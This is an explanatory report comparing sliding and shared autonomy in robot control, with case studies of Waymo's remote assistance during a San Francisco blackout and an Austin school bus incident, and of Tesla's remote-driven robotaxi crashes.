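### Experiments that compare switching and blending

*SAPS* directly compares equal blending with a takeover rule, a form of sliding autonomy in which only the operator can start a handover. Both were tested with the same keyboard, operator, VLA and ten simulated tasks. Takeover had the higher success rate on four tasks, equal blending on four, and they tied on two. Equal blending was 2.1 s faster on average, with almost the same amount of human input.

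For tasks like these, it hardly mattered whether the VLA kept half the control during a correction. The agreement rule's success rate was four to five points higher, but it used a gamepad and needed nearly three times as much human input as the other two, so it's unclear whether the rule or the gamepad made the difference. Zhou and colleagues report no hardware results for takeover.

*Assistron* (Song, Fu et al., 2026) combines switching and blending in one system for household tasks. The user gives a spoken instruction, and a VLA moves the arm towards the object. The robot requests help when the VLA is about to open or close the gripper and a detector using the wrist camera estimates that the gripper is about to grasp or release something. The software then suspends the VLA's gripper command, and the user guides the arm with a joystick while the VLA continues to assist. The VLA regains full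 control once the user has completed the grasp or release. Users can also step in at any other time.

These requests depend on the phase of the task, not on signs of failure, so the robot asks for help even with grasps it would have managed alone. Hagenow and colleagues describe the same weakness in surgical systems that always hand control to the surgeon for suturing, even though the surgeon is rarely needed.

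During the joystick phase, *Assistron* combines commands using Bayes' rule instead of a weighted sum, treating the user's command as an imprecise measurement of the intended movement. This matters when the VLA has several good options. Suppose the VLA could pass an obstacle by moving left or right at 10 cm/s, with equal probability, and the user pushes gently right at 3 cm/s. If the VLA produces the leftward action, an equal blend moves the arm left at 3.5 cm/s, against the user's wishes and towards the obstacle. If each option varies by about 1 cm/s and the user's command is accurate to about 5 cm/s, Bayes' rule gives a 91% chance that the arm goes right, at about 9.7 cm/s. *Assistron* approximates this by nudging the VLA's action towards the user's command at each stage of generating it.

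On one task, putting a grape in a drawer, the Bayesian method was significantly faster than direct joystick control. It also produced shorter paths than either direct control or a weighted sum. Operators use direct control in an ordinary takeover, so this is some evidence that a policy can usefully keep contributing while a human steers. However, the joystick had fewer directions of movement than the arm, so the VLA had more to contribute than it would have with a better controller.

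Seventeen novices then used the whole system to rearrange a table, a job with five parts and a seven-minute limit:

| | VLA with spoken commands | Direct joystick | *Assistron* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts completed | 13.7% | 96.3% | 91.3% |
| Average time | Timed out | 305.9 s | 324.5 s |
| Share of time with active user input | Not reported | 100% | 56.5% |

*Assistron* was slightly slower and less successful than direct control, but it reduced joystick time from 306 s to about 135 s. Active time, which includes spoken commands, fell by about 40%, somewhat less than the halving that Song and colleagues report. Participants found *Assistron* less mentally and physically demanding, and even rated it as quicker. They also trusted it less than the joystick, which fits the preference for control in the two earlier user studies. The participants were all able-bodied, but the system is meant for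 people with motor impairments, who may value the saved effort more.

No experiment covered here compares blending with system-initiative sliding autonomy. That comparison would matter most to a company with many robots, because the two differ mainly in how much attention they need from the operator.

### One task under both arrangements

A robot that must put a packet of cream cheese in a basket illustrates how the two arrangements differ. In both cases, the packet has been moved, and the robot's policy reaches for the old location.

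| | Sliding autonomy | Shared autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Who acts at each instant | The policy or the human | Both, in proportions set by the software |
| Must the software infer intent? | Not to carry out the human's commands | Usually, unless the user states the goal |
| Must the human attend throughout? | Not if the robot can ask for help | Yes, while the commands are being combined |
| How many robots can one person serve? | Several, if requests are rare and brief | Usually one |
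| Who is answerable for a movement? | The log shows which side commanded it | The movement may match neither side's command |

With sliding autonomy, the operator takes over, moves the gripper to the packet and returns control. The software can follow the operator's commands without inferring the goal behind them. It may still need to infer that goal when deciding whether to take control back. In the Birmingham corridor, conflicts arose because the software kept driving a robot away from signs the operator wanted to read. With shared autonomy, the software has to interpret each command straight away, because its own contribution can help or hinder the operator.

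The amount of input an operator gives can understate how much attention a robot needs. Under equal blending in simulation, the operator gave commands in only 10.8% of time steps, but had to watch the robot all the time because it never asked for help. One person could therefore realistically serve one robot, not the nine or so that the fan-out formula gives for that level of input. A review of 195 papers by Hagenow and colleagues separates methods that save human time, by letting the person do something else, from methods that save human input while the person keeps watching. It puts 31 papers in the first group and 43 in the second. Only 10 papers aimed mainly at letting one person direct several robots. The largest group, with 111 papers, aimed to help a single person give better input, for example by steadying a surgeon's hand.

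Responsibility for a collision is harder to assign when commands are combined. Suppose the VLA commands a movement to the right, the operator pushes forward, and the arm travels diagonally into a glass. Either command alone would have missed it. An engineer can reconstruct the collision from the two stored commands and the value of α, but neither the operator nor the policy commanded that path. The designer who wrote the mixing rule arguably bears more of the responsibility than under sliding autonomy. Responsibility can also be unclear under sliding autonomy, even with a log of who had control, because an operator may receive control too late to prevent a collision.

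### Disagreement over the terms

Many researchers don't separate shared control from shared autonomy in this way. According to Hagenow and colleagues, engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory were using "shared control" in the early 1970s for systems that adjusted an operator's commands to fit the task. The term "shared autonomy" followed nearly twenty years later in work on ROTEX, a German space robot whose developers used the two terms interchangeably.

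Later attempts to distinguish "shared control" from "shared autonomy" have not caught on. A survey by Selvaggio and others reserved "shared control" for systems in which the human sets the level of autonomy and "shared autonomy" for those in which the software adjusts it. By that definition, much system-initiative sliding autonomy would count as shared autonomy. In a later review, Hagenow and colleagues treat the terms as synonyms and expect both to survive. They also include traded control, in which human and robot take turns, and counted 12 papers on it and 32 on blending inputs.

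Some authors use "shared autonomy" only for cases where the robot asks for help, which is the same as system-initiative sliding autonomy. *Failure Recovery with Shared Autonomy* (Sankaran, Pitzer and Osentoski, submitted in 2011) defines it as the partial or full replacement of an action the robot has to execute. When a step failed, the software first tried to restore the conditions the step needed or went back to an earlier step. It called a human expert if that step often failed, or if a moderately unreliable step failed again on the next try. The expert could then mark the object in a camera picture or teleoperate the arm.

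Sankaran and colleagues report that their software cut human intervention from 26% to 4% of 150 attempts at moving an object, and from 46% to 9% of 100 attempts at fetching a drink. The higher figures are the shares of attempts in which the software recovered from a failure, on the assumption that a person would otherwise have had to help. They don't come from a separate test without the software.

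Trautman (2015), in *A Unified Approach to 3 Basic Challenges in Shared Autonomy*, makes a more theoretical argument for joining the two ideas. He objects that sliding autonomy usually calculates how much control each side should have in one step and mixes their commands in another. His model does both at once:

P(h, f) ∝ ψ(h, f) × P(h) × P(f)

- h is the path the human's commands point to, and P(h) expresses how certain the software is about it.
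- f is the robot's path, and P(f) expresses the certainty about that.
- ψ is larger when the two paths are similar.

The robot follows the most probable combination. In a simplified case where the two paths must coincide and both uncertainties are bell-shaped, each side's weight is proportional to 1 divided by its variance. If the variance is 1 for the human and 4 for the robot, the human has 80% of the influence. If a poor radio link then delays the human's commands by two seconds, they become a less reliable guide to what the human wants now. If this raises the human's variance to 16, the human's influence drops to 20%. Control shifts towards the robot without a separate switching rule, which is why Trautman calls sliding autonomy a "natural by-product" of the model.

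The mathematics partly supports Trautman, because a takeover is a blend in which one side has all the weight, and *SAPS* programs it that way. But his model gives the robot no way to ask for help. If the human and the robot both become uncertain, the robot still follows the best combination it can find, and Trautman expects its navigation to degrade gradually. A robot with sliding autonomy could stop and call someone. The formula also assumes that the human is already sending commands, so it doesn't cover which operator to call or how long that person needs to understand the scene.

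## Waymo's robotaxis, which put questions to remote staff

When a Waymo robotaxi's software can't determine with confidence how to proceed, the car slows down or stops and sends a question to a remote assistance agent, a person in a remote office. The software controls steering, braking and acceleration throughout. The agent contributes only a fact or a suggestion, much as the operator did in the collaborative control of the late 1990s.

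### From the question to the answer

Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) gives the example of roadworks where the cones stand in an unusual pattern. The car sends a remote agent a question about which lane the cones close. The agent can view live video from the car's outside cameras and a 3D drawing of what the software has detected, and can rewind the video to see how the situation arose. Sellner's group gave its operators a similar replay. According to a company statement quoted in The Autopian's *A lot of the reactions to Waymo AVs using human intervention*, many of the questions are multiple choice.

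In harder cases, the agent can also mark a lane as closed, ask the car to use a particular lane, or propose a path. The software then checks the suggestion against what the sensors detect. In one of Waymo's demonstration videos, the car delays taking a suggested path because a cyclist is about to enter it.

The car continues to assess the scene while it waits for a remote agent to reply. In a letter to Senator Edward Markey (2026), Ryan McNamara, Waymo's head of operations, writes that the software resolves the vast majority of its questions before an agent replies. Agents' replies arrive within seconds on average. The software sends some questions as an extra check, even when it could confidently proceed.

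This is a system-initiative design. The car detects a problem and requests help, and other software routes the request to an available agent certified for that type of request. Agents don't watch cars between requests, so nobody corrects a car that makes an error with high confidence. The car never gives up control, so the design avoids the step of returning control that caused Sellner's team such trouble.

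Some situations need more than advice from remote staff. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) describes a Waymo that blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting in Austin, Texas. A police officer got in and drove the car out of the way. Waymo has a tool for moving a stopped car remotely, but built it to get cars off high-speed roads and onto the shoulder. An agent can prompt the car to move forward at 2 mph with the steering at a fixed angle. According to McNamara, nobody had used the tool outside training as of February 2026.

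### Seventy agents for three thousand cars

Waymo reported in *Advice, not control*, a post of 17 February 2026, that about 70 agents are on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. About half work in the United States, at one site in Arizona and one in Michigan, and the rest work at two sites in the Philippines. The 70 include the Event Response Team, which works only from the United States and deals with collisions, police and towing, so fewer agents may be free to answer ordinary questions.

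Waymo has about 43 cars for each remote agent on duty, a far higher fan-out than the eight to twelve robots per operator in earlier experiments, although some of the cars will be parked or charging at any moment. Waymo keeps its request rate confidential, but its other figures limit how much agent time each trip can use. Seventy agents on duty around the clock supply 11,760 hours of work a week, while Waymo's cars make more than 400,000 paid trips. The average trip can therefore use at most about 106 seconds of an agent's time, even if agents are never idle. If each answer took 30 seconds, agents could give an average of at most three or four answers per trip.

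Waymo measures how correctly and quickly agents handle requests. It withdraws an agent's certificate immediately after a mistake and requires retraining before the agent can return. In 2025 the certification company TÜV SÜD spent several days at one of the sites and, according to McNamara, confirmed that Waymo followed the industry's best practice for remote assistance.

### The blackout of 20 December 2025

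On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo had programmed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Sometimes a car first sent a request for a remote agent to confirm that it could go, and waited at the junction until somebody answered.

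Waymo (2026) gave a timeline of events in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission. The first traffic signals failed at around noon, and for several hours the cars had no notable trouble. At about 3 p.m. Waymo began returning some cars to the depot because its own facilities had lost power. At about 5 p.m. the number of confirmation requests rose far above normal and the agents fell behind. Some cars stood at dark junctions waiting for an answer, which added to the congestion. Waymo suspended the service at about 5.55 p.m. and stepped up its efforts to park its cars or return them to the depot.

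Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that met the state's definition of a car unable to proceed without outside help. The car drove on by itself after more than 96% of these stops, and people had to retrieve it after the rest. According to the filing, the total includes stops in ordinary traffic and behind other stationary vehicles, so it overstates the number at dark signals.

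The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) describes the effects in its account of a city hearing in March 2026. At least three Waymo cars directly hindered the emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire. People had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times, and first responders did so at least twice. The account also mentions over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, which must be the number of stops, since only 829 cars were there. The surge in requests also slowed Waymo's hotline for first responders, and city officials complained that the company once took almost an hour to respond.

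Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who studies the safety of self-driving cars, told Fortune that this looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software fault in the cars. He thought the company couldn't cope with so many cars needing help at once and should have suspended the service as soon as they began to have trouble. Waymo's timeline is some evidence for his view, since almost an hour passed between the surge and the suspension.

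Still, the cars' software contributed to the problem by generating the requests. Waymo says it introduced the confirmation checks out of caution during early deployment, and that they had worked in smaller outages. A check that staff nearly always approve is manageable in a small fleet, but it becomes a bigger problem when hundreds of cars need it within an hour and each one blocks a junction until it gets an answer.

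### What a car does while nobody answers

In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar who works on automated driving, is more concerned with the wait itself. He cites the engineering standard that sorts driving systems into levels. At level 4, which Waymo claims for its cars, the system has to reach a minimal risk condition without a human's help. At level 3, it may rely on a person to take over. Smith says level 3 is arguably the better description of a car that simply pauses in a live traffic lane where a human driver wouldn't. He has spent four years trying to get the standard to say how safe a minimal risk condition has to be.

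Interiano (2026), in *Aurora's Responses to Request for Information*, describes a firmer fallback for Aurora's driverless trucks. If no specialist answers, for whatever reason, the truck makes a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway. McNamara describes something similar for Waymo's cars when they lose their connection, but in San Francisco the problem was a backlog, and the cars kept waiting. A time limit on the wait would have covered this case. After a minute without an answer, for example, the car could take its turn as at any four-way stop, or pull over if taking its turn seemed too risky. Pulling over isn't always possible in a jam, which is a reason to set a short limit.

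Smith also noticed in the pictures that some robotaxis were blocking others. To clear them, staff may have to free one particular car first, as with the delivery robots at the gateway, but a system that treats each car's request separately cannot identify that car. Smith suspects that the industry's software for sorting and assigning requests works poorly once they exceed the staff's capacity, and that this can lengthen delays beyond what the staff shortage alone would cause.

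### Why correlated requests break a staffing ratio

An example with invented numbers shows how a staffing level that works every ordinary day can fail within minutes. Suppose an agent takes 30 s to answer a request, so each agent can answer 120 an hour and 70 agents can answer 8,400. Suppose also that each of 3,000 cars sends a request after every 30 minutes of driving. On average, this keeps 49 of the 70 agents busy. If the cars' requests are unrelated, the number of agents needed at any moment will usually stay within about 14 of that average, so a car hardly ever has to wait.

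If the power fails in one city and 1,000 of the cars each start sending a request after every five minutes of driving, those cars alone will send 12,000 requests an hour, 3,600 more than all the agents can answer.

The backlog doesn't grow by 3,600 every hour indefinitely, because a car that is waiting at one dark signal can't reach the next one. It grows until enough cars are standing still. If the agents served only these 1,000 cars, the queue would settle when each request took 99 s to reach an agent:

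Time per request = 300 s driving + 99 s waiting + 30 s being answered = 429 s

At that pace, 1,000 cars send 8,400 requests an hour, exactly what the agents can handle. At any moment, about 300 of the cars are stopped, with 70 being helped by an agent and 230 waiting in the queue.

The other 2,000 cars still need help. If every request joins a single queue, the wait rises to just over six minutes in every city, even for a car in Phoenix with a question about traffic cones. About 570 of the 1,000 cars in the blackout are then standing still. This assumes that every car stops while it waits, which is too pessimistic for questions that a car can resolve by itself. Cummings and Mitchell added this kind of queueing delay to the fan-out formula.

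The company could hire more people, but it would need about 124 agents just to keep up with the requests in this example, and most of the extra 54 would have nothing to do on an ordinary day. It could also have the cars send fewer requests. If the cars in the blackout sent one after every 15 minutes of driving instead of every five, an average of 65 agents would be busy, and the existing 70 would be barely enough.

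Waymo mainly chose the second course. It can now mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars there more context and reduces their requests about dark signals. It also set up an internal alert for sudden increases in these requests so staff can react sooner. At the hearing, company representatives said they had created a system for prioritizing operational problems and had given emergency hotline staff more training.

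The first two measures apply to dark signals. An earthquake, which Koopman raised as the worse case, would also block roads and leave debris and people in the street, and the cars might send questions about all of these at once. It might damage the mobile network too, in which case adding more agents would not help.

McNamara writes that the cars send fewer requests per mile as the software improves, and that staffing levels will change accordingly. But a company that sets its staffing by the average request rate will be less prepared for a surge as its cars improve, unless the improvement also covers the rare situations that make many cars ask for help at once. In the example, suppose the cars come to need help half as often on ordinary days, and the company cuts the number of agents on duty from 70 to 35. A blackout that still made 1,000 cars ask every five minutes would require 91 agents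 for those cars alone, which is 2.6 times the staff on duty instead of 1.3 times.

At the hearing, Waymo's representatives declined to say how long disabled cars had blocked traffic, how many remote staff the company had for each car in operation, or when it would increase its capacity to respond.

### The school bus on East Oltorf Street

In San Francisco the answers came too late. In Austin on 12 January 2026, an answer came promptly enough, and it was wrong.

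Texas law requires drivers to stop for a school bus that is showing its stop signals, and to stay stopped. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed what happened from video. A bus had stopped in the right-hand westbound lane of East Oltorf Street to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms extended. It was a clear, dry morning. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), which is preliminary, gives this order of events:

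1. A Waymo with nobody in it, coming the other way, was the first vehicle to stop for the bus.
2. Three other vehicles drove past the bus in the lane beside it.
3. The Waymo sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?"
4. A fourth vehicle passed the bus, in the lane beside the Waymo.
5. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No".
6. The Waymo drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out, and a vehicle behind did the same.

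Six vehicles, including the Waymo, passed the bus, and none crashed. At first the Waymo did better than the other five. It would have obeyed the law if it had stayed where it was until the arms folded in, without asking remote staff. Most designs for sliding autonomy assume that the human will do at least as well as the robot, but here the human turned a correct action into a violation.

The wording of the question may have contributed. It asks both whether the vehicle is a school bus and whether its signals are active, so a "No" could mean that the agent thought the lights were off or that the agent took the vehicle for another kind of bus. Two separate questions would have let the software compare each answer with its own detections. If the agent had said that the vehicle wasn't a school bus, for instance, the software could have checked that answer against the vehicle's shape, colour and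 stop arms.

A mistaken "No" to the question was also more dangerous than a mistaken "Yes", because it sent the empty car past a bus that was loading children, while a mistaken "Yes" would only have made the car wait briefly. A designer can reduce that risk by adding a "can't tell" option that keeps the car stopped, or by asking the agent to confirm that the stop arms have folded in before the car moves. The NTSB's account doesn't list the options the agent had.

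It also doesn't explain the mistake. Strobing lights are dark for part of each cycle, so the agent could have glanced at them while they were off. Four vehicles had gone past by the time the agent replied, which might have suggested that the bus wasn't loading. Waymo also scores its agents partly on speed. Any of these could have contributed, as could a misclick.

### Why the car accepted the answer

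Waymo says its software can reject an agent's advice, and the car's own cameras were pointed at the bus. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a 2026 report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, notes that all seven companies it questioned gave similar assurances, and argues that the Austin incident casts doubt on them. The report asks whether the agent held a US driving licence, whether a slow connection had delivered outdated information, and why the car followed unsafe advice.

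The last of these is the hardest to explain. Waymo's policy of accepting Philippine driving licences has no obvious bearing on an agent in Michigan. A delay of a fraction of a second doesn't explain the error either, because the stop arms were still extended when the car drove past.

Part of the explanation may lie in when a car asks. It sends a question mostly when its own perception is in doubt, and so its perception is then at its weakest as a check on the reply. Bayes' rule shows how much this matters:

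P(active after a "No") = (p × e) / [p × e + (1 − p) × (1 − e)]

Here p is the probability that the signals are active, as the car judges it before the reply, and e is the chance that an agent gives the wrong answer. If agents are wrong 2% of the time (an invented figure), the results are:

| Car's own estimate that the signals are active | After one "No" | After a "No" from each of two agents |
|---|---|---|
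| 50% | 2.0% | 0.04% |
| 80% | 7.5% | 0.17% |
| 99% | 67% | 4.0% |

A car that was 99% sure the signals were active should have stayed where it was, because they were still more likely to be active than not after the agent's "No". At 80%, the car would have had good reason to believe the agent, but it would still have faced a 1 in 13 chance of passing a bus with active signals. That risk is not worth taking when the car can wait a little longer. Asking a second agent reduces the risk a great deal, though by less than the table shows if both agents see the same misleading picture.

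The software may therefore have been quite uncertain, or it may have been fairly sure and given the answer too much weight. It may also have treated an answer to a factual question as settled. It isn't clear from public accounts which of these happened, and each would need a different fix.

The checks Waymo describes may also be the wrong kind for this case. McNamara says the software rejects suggested paths that are unsafe under current conditions, as with the cyclist. But a car can break the law by passing a stopped bus even if it comes near no one, because the law is meant to protect children who haven't yet stepped into the road. When Waymo reported an earlier school bus fault, it stressed that the sensors for avoiding people and collisions had been fully working as the cars drove past. That is reassuring about the risk of hitting a child, but it also suggests that a wrong answer about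 a traffic rule could get past a safeguard designed to prevent collisions.

Koopman, in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, contends that Waymo's remote staff are drivers "in a very real sense", even though they aren't full teleoperators. Waymo describes their role as "advice, not control". Each description fits part of what happened in Austin. The software controlled every movement of the car, but the agent's one-word answer determined whether it would pass the bus. A distinction based on who steers overlooks such decisions, and a rule that set standards only for remote driving wouldn't cover the agent who made this one.

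### Waymo's wider record with school buses

Before the wrong answer in Austin, Waymo's cars had a fault that did not involve remote staff. Waymo described it to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety, in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). A software release of August 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. Some cars that had stopped for a school bus then calculated that they were in its way, and drove on to clear the path. Waymo knew of 12 related citations and no collisions. It installed a correction on all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November 2025.

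The Austin school district asked Waymo that month to stop operating while school buses were out, and the company refused. CBS News reported in *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* that Waymo's cars had committed at least two dozen school bus violations in Austin by late January, at least four of them after the correction. Mauricio Peña, Waymo's chief safety officer, replied that the cars safely handle thousands of encounters with school buses every week and that none of the events had involved a collision. He said the company was confident its cars did better around school buses than human drivers.

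In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman estimates the opposite, that Waymo's violation rate is much worse than that of human drivers, perhaps ten times worse, though he calls this a back-of-the-envelope figure. Peña mentions that human drivers in Austin had committed more than 10,000 such violations a year, but they vastly outnumber Waymo's cars, so the comparison depends on how often each group meets a stopped bus, and neither statement gives those numbers. Austin's count is also likely to be more complete than most, because its buses carry cameras that record vehicles passing the stop arm. In Atlanta, Koopman notes, the reports depended on somebody seeing a car pass.

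His more practical complaint is that Waymo kept driving when it could have taken its cars off the roads during school bus hours, put safety drivers in them, or used the tracking apps that show where the buses are. He asks what evidence of lawbreaking would make a company withdraw its cars, and whether people outside the company should help decide. He points out that a human driver with dozens of these violations would probably have lost their licence.

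In November 2026, NHTSA began a recall query covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles to find out whether the correction had worked and what caused the incidents that followed it, according to *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times. The agency said most of the incidents it had identified took place after Waymo finished installing the correction. Waymo responded that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026.

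A recall query isn't a finding of fault. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) says that the total number of incidents is hidden, so outsiders can't tell how many "most" is. They also can't tell how many of the cars in the later incidents had asked an agent first, as the one on East Oltorf Street did. The remedy lies mainly in the driving software unless many had, in which case Waymo also has to change what its cars ask and how much they rely on the reply. The NTSB is investigating the East Oltorf Street incident along with the others in Austin. It opened the investigation in January 2026, and Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months.

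## Tesla's robotaxis, which remote staff may drive

Tesla has run a robotaxi service in Austin since June 2025. Its remote staff can respond to a car's request for guidance and can also steer the car, which Waymo's remote agents can't do. Karen Steakley (2026), a public policy director at Tesla, described the arrangement in a letter to Senator Edward Markey dated 26 March 2026.

A remote assistance session starts when the car's software or a passenger asks for help. Tesla's internal software assigns the request to an operator in Austin or Palo Alto, and operators can't connect to a car at will. They can talk to the passengers, advise the car, change its destination, restart its systems, or move it a short way forwards or backwards. If all of that fails, an operator may drive the car remotely.

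The car's software must approve the takeover. Steakley writes in one place that the software does so only at 2 mph or less, and in another that the car must be stationary. The software then caps the speed at 10 mph, limits acceleration, and checks the connection and the car's systems before it accepts commands.

Steakley argues that remote driving lets a car in an awkward place move off promptly, without waiting for a first responder or a Tesla employee to fetch it. During the San Francisco blackout, for example, an available remote driver might have moved some of the stranded Waymos within a minute if the network was working.

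One objection to remote driving is that the network can fail. If the link drops, a car that only takes advice can keep driving or pull over, but a car under remote control loses its driver. Its software must then stop the car or take over in the middle of a manoeuvre it couldn't perform on its own. Markey had asked what happens when a connection fails. Steakley describes the checks before a command but not what the car does if the link drops partway through.

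Futurism, summarising a Wired article, names delay and the operator's incomplete awareness of the scene as two other risks. Both get worse with speed. At 2 mph, the limit for Waymo's emergency tool, a car takes about 22 s to move 20 m. At Tesla's limit of 10 mph, it takes 4.5 s, about 18 s less. The time saved could matter a lot on a fast road but hardly at all in an alley.

### How delay affects steering

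Remote driving adds delay because video takes time to reach the operator and commands take time to reach the car. At 10 mph, a car covers about 1.3 m in 300 ms, so if the video is 300 ms old, the car is 1.3 m further along than it looks. If a pedestrian then steps out, the operator takes 500 ms to react, and the command takes another 100 ms to arrive, the car travels 4 m before it starts to brake, compared with 2.2 m for a driver behind the wheel with the same reaction time.

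Steering suffers in a different way, because the operator is correcting an error that has since changed. A simple model shows the effect:

Speed of correction at time t = k × x(t − τ)

- x is how far the car is from the line the operator wants it to follow.
- τ is the total delay, including the operator's reaction time.
- k is how strongly the operator corrects.

If k × τ is no more than 1/e, or about 0.37, the car settles on the line without crossing it. Above that, it overshoots and swings back, and above π/2, or about 1.57, each swing is wider than the last. With a reaction time of 500 ms and no other delay, an operator who is 1 m off the line can start moving back at up to 0.74 m/s without overshooting. Another 300 ms of delay lowers the limit to 0.46 m/s. An operator who keeps correcting at the earlier rate will cross the line and could hit a car parked on the other side. Real steering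 is harder because turning the wheel changes the car's direction before its position.

People cope with delay by slowing down. In the 1960s, William Ferrell of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found that people operating a remote arm under delay would make a small movement, wait to see the result, and then make another. A remote driver can do this when a car is creeping out of an alley but not when it is joining moving traffic, which is a good reason to cap the speed and to start from a standstill.

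People often reduce the evidence from road driving to a single figure, a delay of 300 ms, from a 2019 study by Stefan Neumeier and others. In letters to seven companies, the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) cites the study for the claim that such a delay can reduce driving performance. Its later report cites the same study for the stronger claim that 300 ms can make remote driving dangerous. The stronger claim needs more evidence, because a person may hold a lane less steadily without coming close to a crash. No single figure could apply at every speed either, because a car travels 1.3 m in 300 ms at 10 mph and 8 m at 60 mph.

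### Five crashes under remote control

Tesla used to withhold the description of every robotaxi crash it reported to NHTSA. No other operator of automated cars did this, according to Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 ‘Robotaxi’ crashes*. In May 2026, Tesla released descriptions of all 17 crashes, two of which involved remote drivers. Both had happened before Steakley wrote to Markey, but her letter left out his question about crashes involving remote staff.

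Electrek (2026) reported a third crash in July. UA.News' *Five Tesla crashes recorded in the US during remote control*, which relays a later Electrek article, gives a total of five in the data NHTSA released in September:

| Date | City | What the car hit | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Austin | A metal fence, after mounting the kerb | 8 mph |
| January 2026 | Austin | A barricade at a construction site | 9 mph |
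| May 2026 | Houston | A tree stump | Not stated |
| August 2026 | Dallas | A parked SUV | About 0.4 mph |
| August 2026 | Austin | A dumpster | About 1 mph |

Delay probably contributed little to the two August crashes. At 0.4 mph a car moves about 5 cm in 300 ms, and at 1 mph about 13 cm. The Dallas car was squeezing between a concrete mixer and the SUV, and the Austin car was in an alley with a utility pole on the other side. The operators more likely misjudged how much room they had, which is hard to gauge from camera images. Someone standing beside the car could have told them.

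The first two crashes are harder to excuse. In July 2025 the car wouldn't move forward, so the safety monitor on board asked for support. The remote operator accelerated, turned left and drove over the kerb into the fence. In January 2026 a monitor asked for help with navigation, and the operator drove into the barricade. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* reports that the monitor was behind the wheel in both cases. If that is right, the monitor was better placed to drive than the remote operator, and Steakley's argument about avoiding a wait didn't apply because the monitor was already in the car.

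The four known crash speeds are all below Tesla's 10 mph limit, so the limit made the crashes milder but didn't prevent them. An automatic stop just before a collision, like the one in the safe mode of Bruemmer's search robot, might have prevented them. Steakley's list of safeguards doesn't include one, though the list may be incomplete. But a car may be stuck because its software detects an obstacle that isn't there. An operator would then need a way to override the stop, perhaps at walking pace and only after confirming that the path is clear.

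The five crashes make up about one in seven of Tesla's 36 robotaxi incident reports. Tesla doesn't disclose how often remote staff drive, so the crash rate is unknown. Five crashes would be alarming if there had been 100 takeovers, but much less so if there had been 10,000. Even a high crash rate wouldn't show that remote staff drive worse than the software, because they take over only where the software has already failed. Knowing the rate would still help a regulator judge whether Tesla should send someone to the car instead of driving it remotely.

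Motorhead (2026), in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, a newsletter critical of Tesla, cites the operators' involvement as a reason to doubt that the cars are at level 4. The crashes don't settle the question, because a car that stops safely by itself could still qualify even if it then needs a person to get it moving. Whether it qualifies depends a lot on where it stops, as Smith argued about Waymo's cars in San Francisco.

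### Senator Markey's questions to seven companies

Steakley's letter was one of seven replies to an inquiry that Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, opened on 3 February 2026. His 14 questions covered what remote staff may do, how often cars need them, where they work, how long messages take, and how companies screen, train and monitor them. He compared remote staff to aircraft dispatchers, regulated professionals who help plan and oversee flights from the ground. His letters also said that remote staff do not directly control steering, braking or acceleration, but Tesla's reply showed that this was wrong in at least one case.

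The replies, together with later correspondence that the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey drew on, give this picture:

| Company | May remote staff drive? | Where they work | Typical one-way delay | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | No | Texas and Pennsylvania | Not given | Not given |
| May Mobility | No | Michigan | 100–140 ms | 500 ms |
| Motional | No | Nevada | 300 ms from the car, 80 ms to it | Not stated |
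| Nuro | No | United States | 200 ms | Not stated |
| Tesla | Yes, up to 10 mph | Texas and California | Not given | Not given |
| Waymo | No, apart from the 2 mph tool | United States and the Philippines | 150 ms in the US, 250 ms abroad | Not stated |
| Zoox | No | United States | Not stated | 333 ms |

Markey asked how long a car waits before a person begins to deal with its request, and how long the car then takes to act on the instruction. Most of the figures in the table cover only the time a message spends travelling. For a car that takes advice, the human part of the wait is usually much longer. If an agent needs 5 s to read and answer a question, an extra 100 ms of network delay adds 2% to that time.

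Markey's office argues that every millisecond may count when a car is suddenly in danger. This argument is strong for remote driving, for which Tesla gave no figures, but weaker for the other six companies, whose cars are supposed to avoid collisions without waiting for remote staff. The office accepts that no research or federal standard has established how much delay would make remote assistance dangerous. Christopher Nalevanko, Zoox's general counsel, writes that a Zoox car wouldn't act on outdated guidance that conflicted with what it sensed, though the school bus incident in Austin showed that such checks can fail.

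Waymo and Senator Markey also disagree about how much distance affects the delay. McNamara argues that the route through the network matters more, because Waymo's American centres are more than 1,000 miles apart and have the same delay. Markey's office answers that the delay from abroad is two-thirds longer. Both are partly right. Light travels about 200 km through optical fibre in a millisecond, and Manila is about 11,000 km from San Francisco, so distance accounts for at least 55 ms of the 250 ms delay. The rest depends on equipment and routing.

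Waymo is also the only company where a large share of remote staff lack a US driving licence. About half hold Philippine licences instead, and McNamara says they train on local American road rules. Motional exempts a few people who can't get a licence because of a physical disability. A licence matters most where staff may drive, as at Tesla, which requires its operators to have held one for at least three years.

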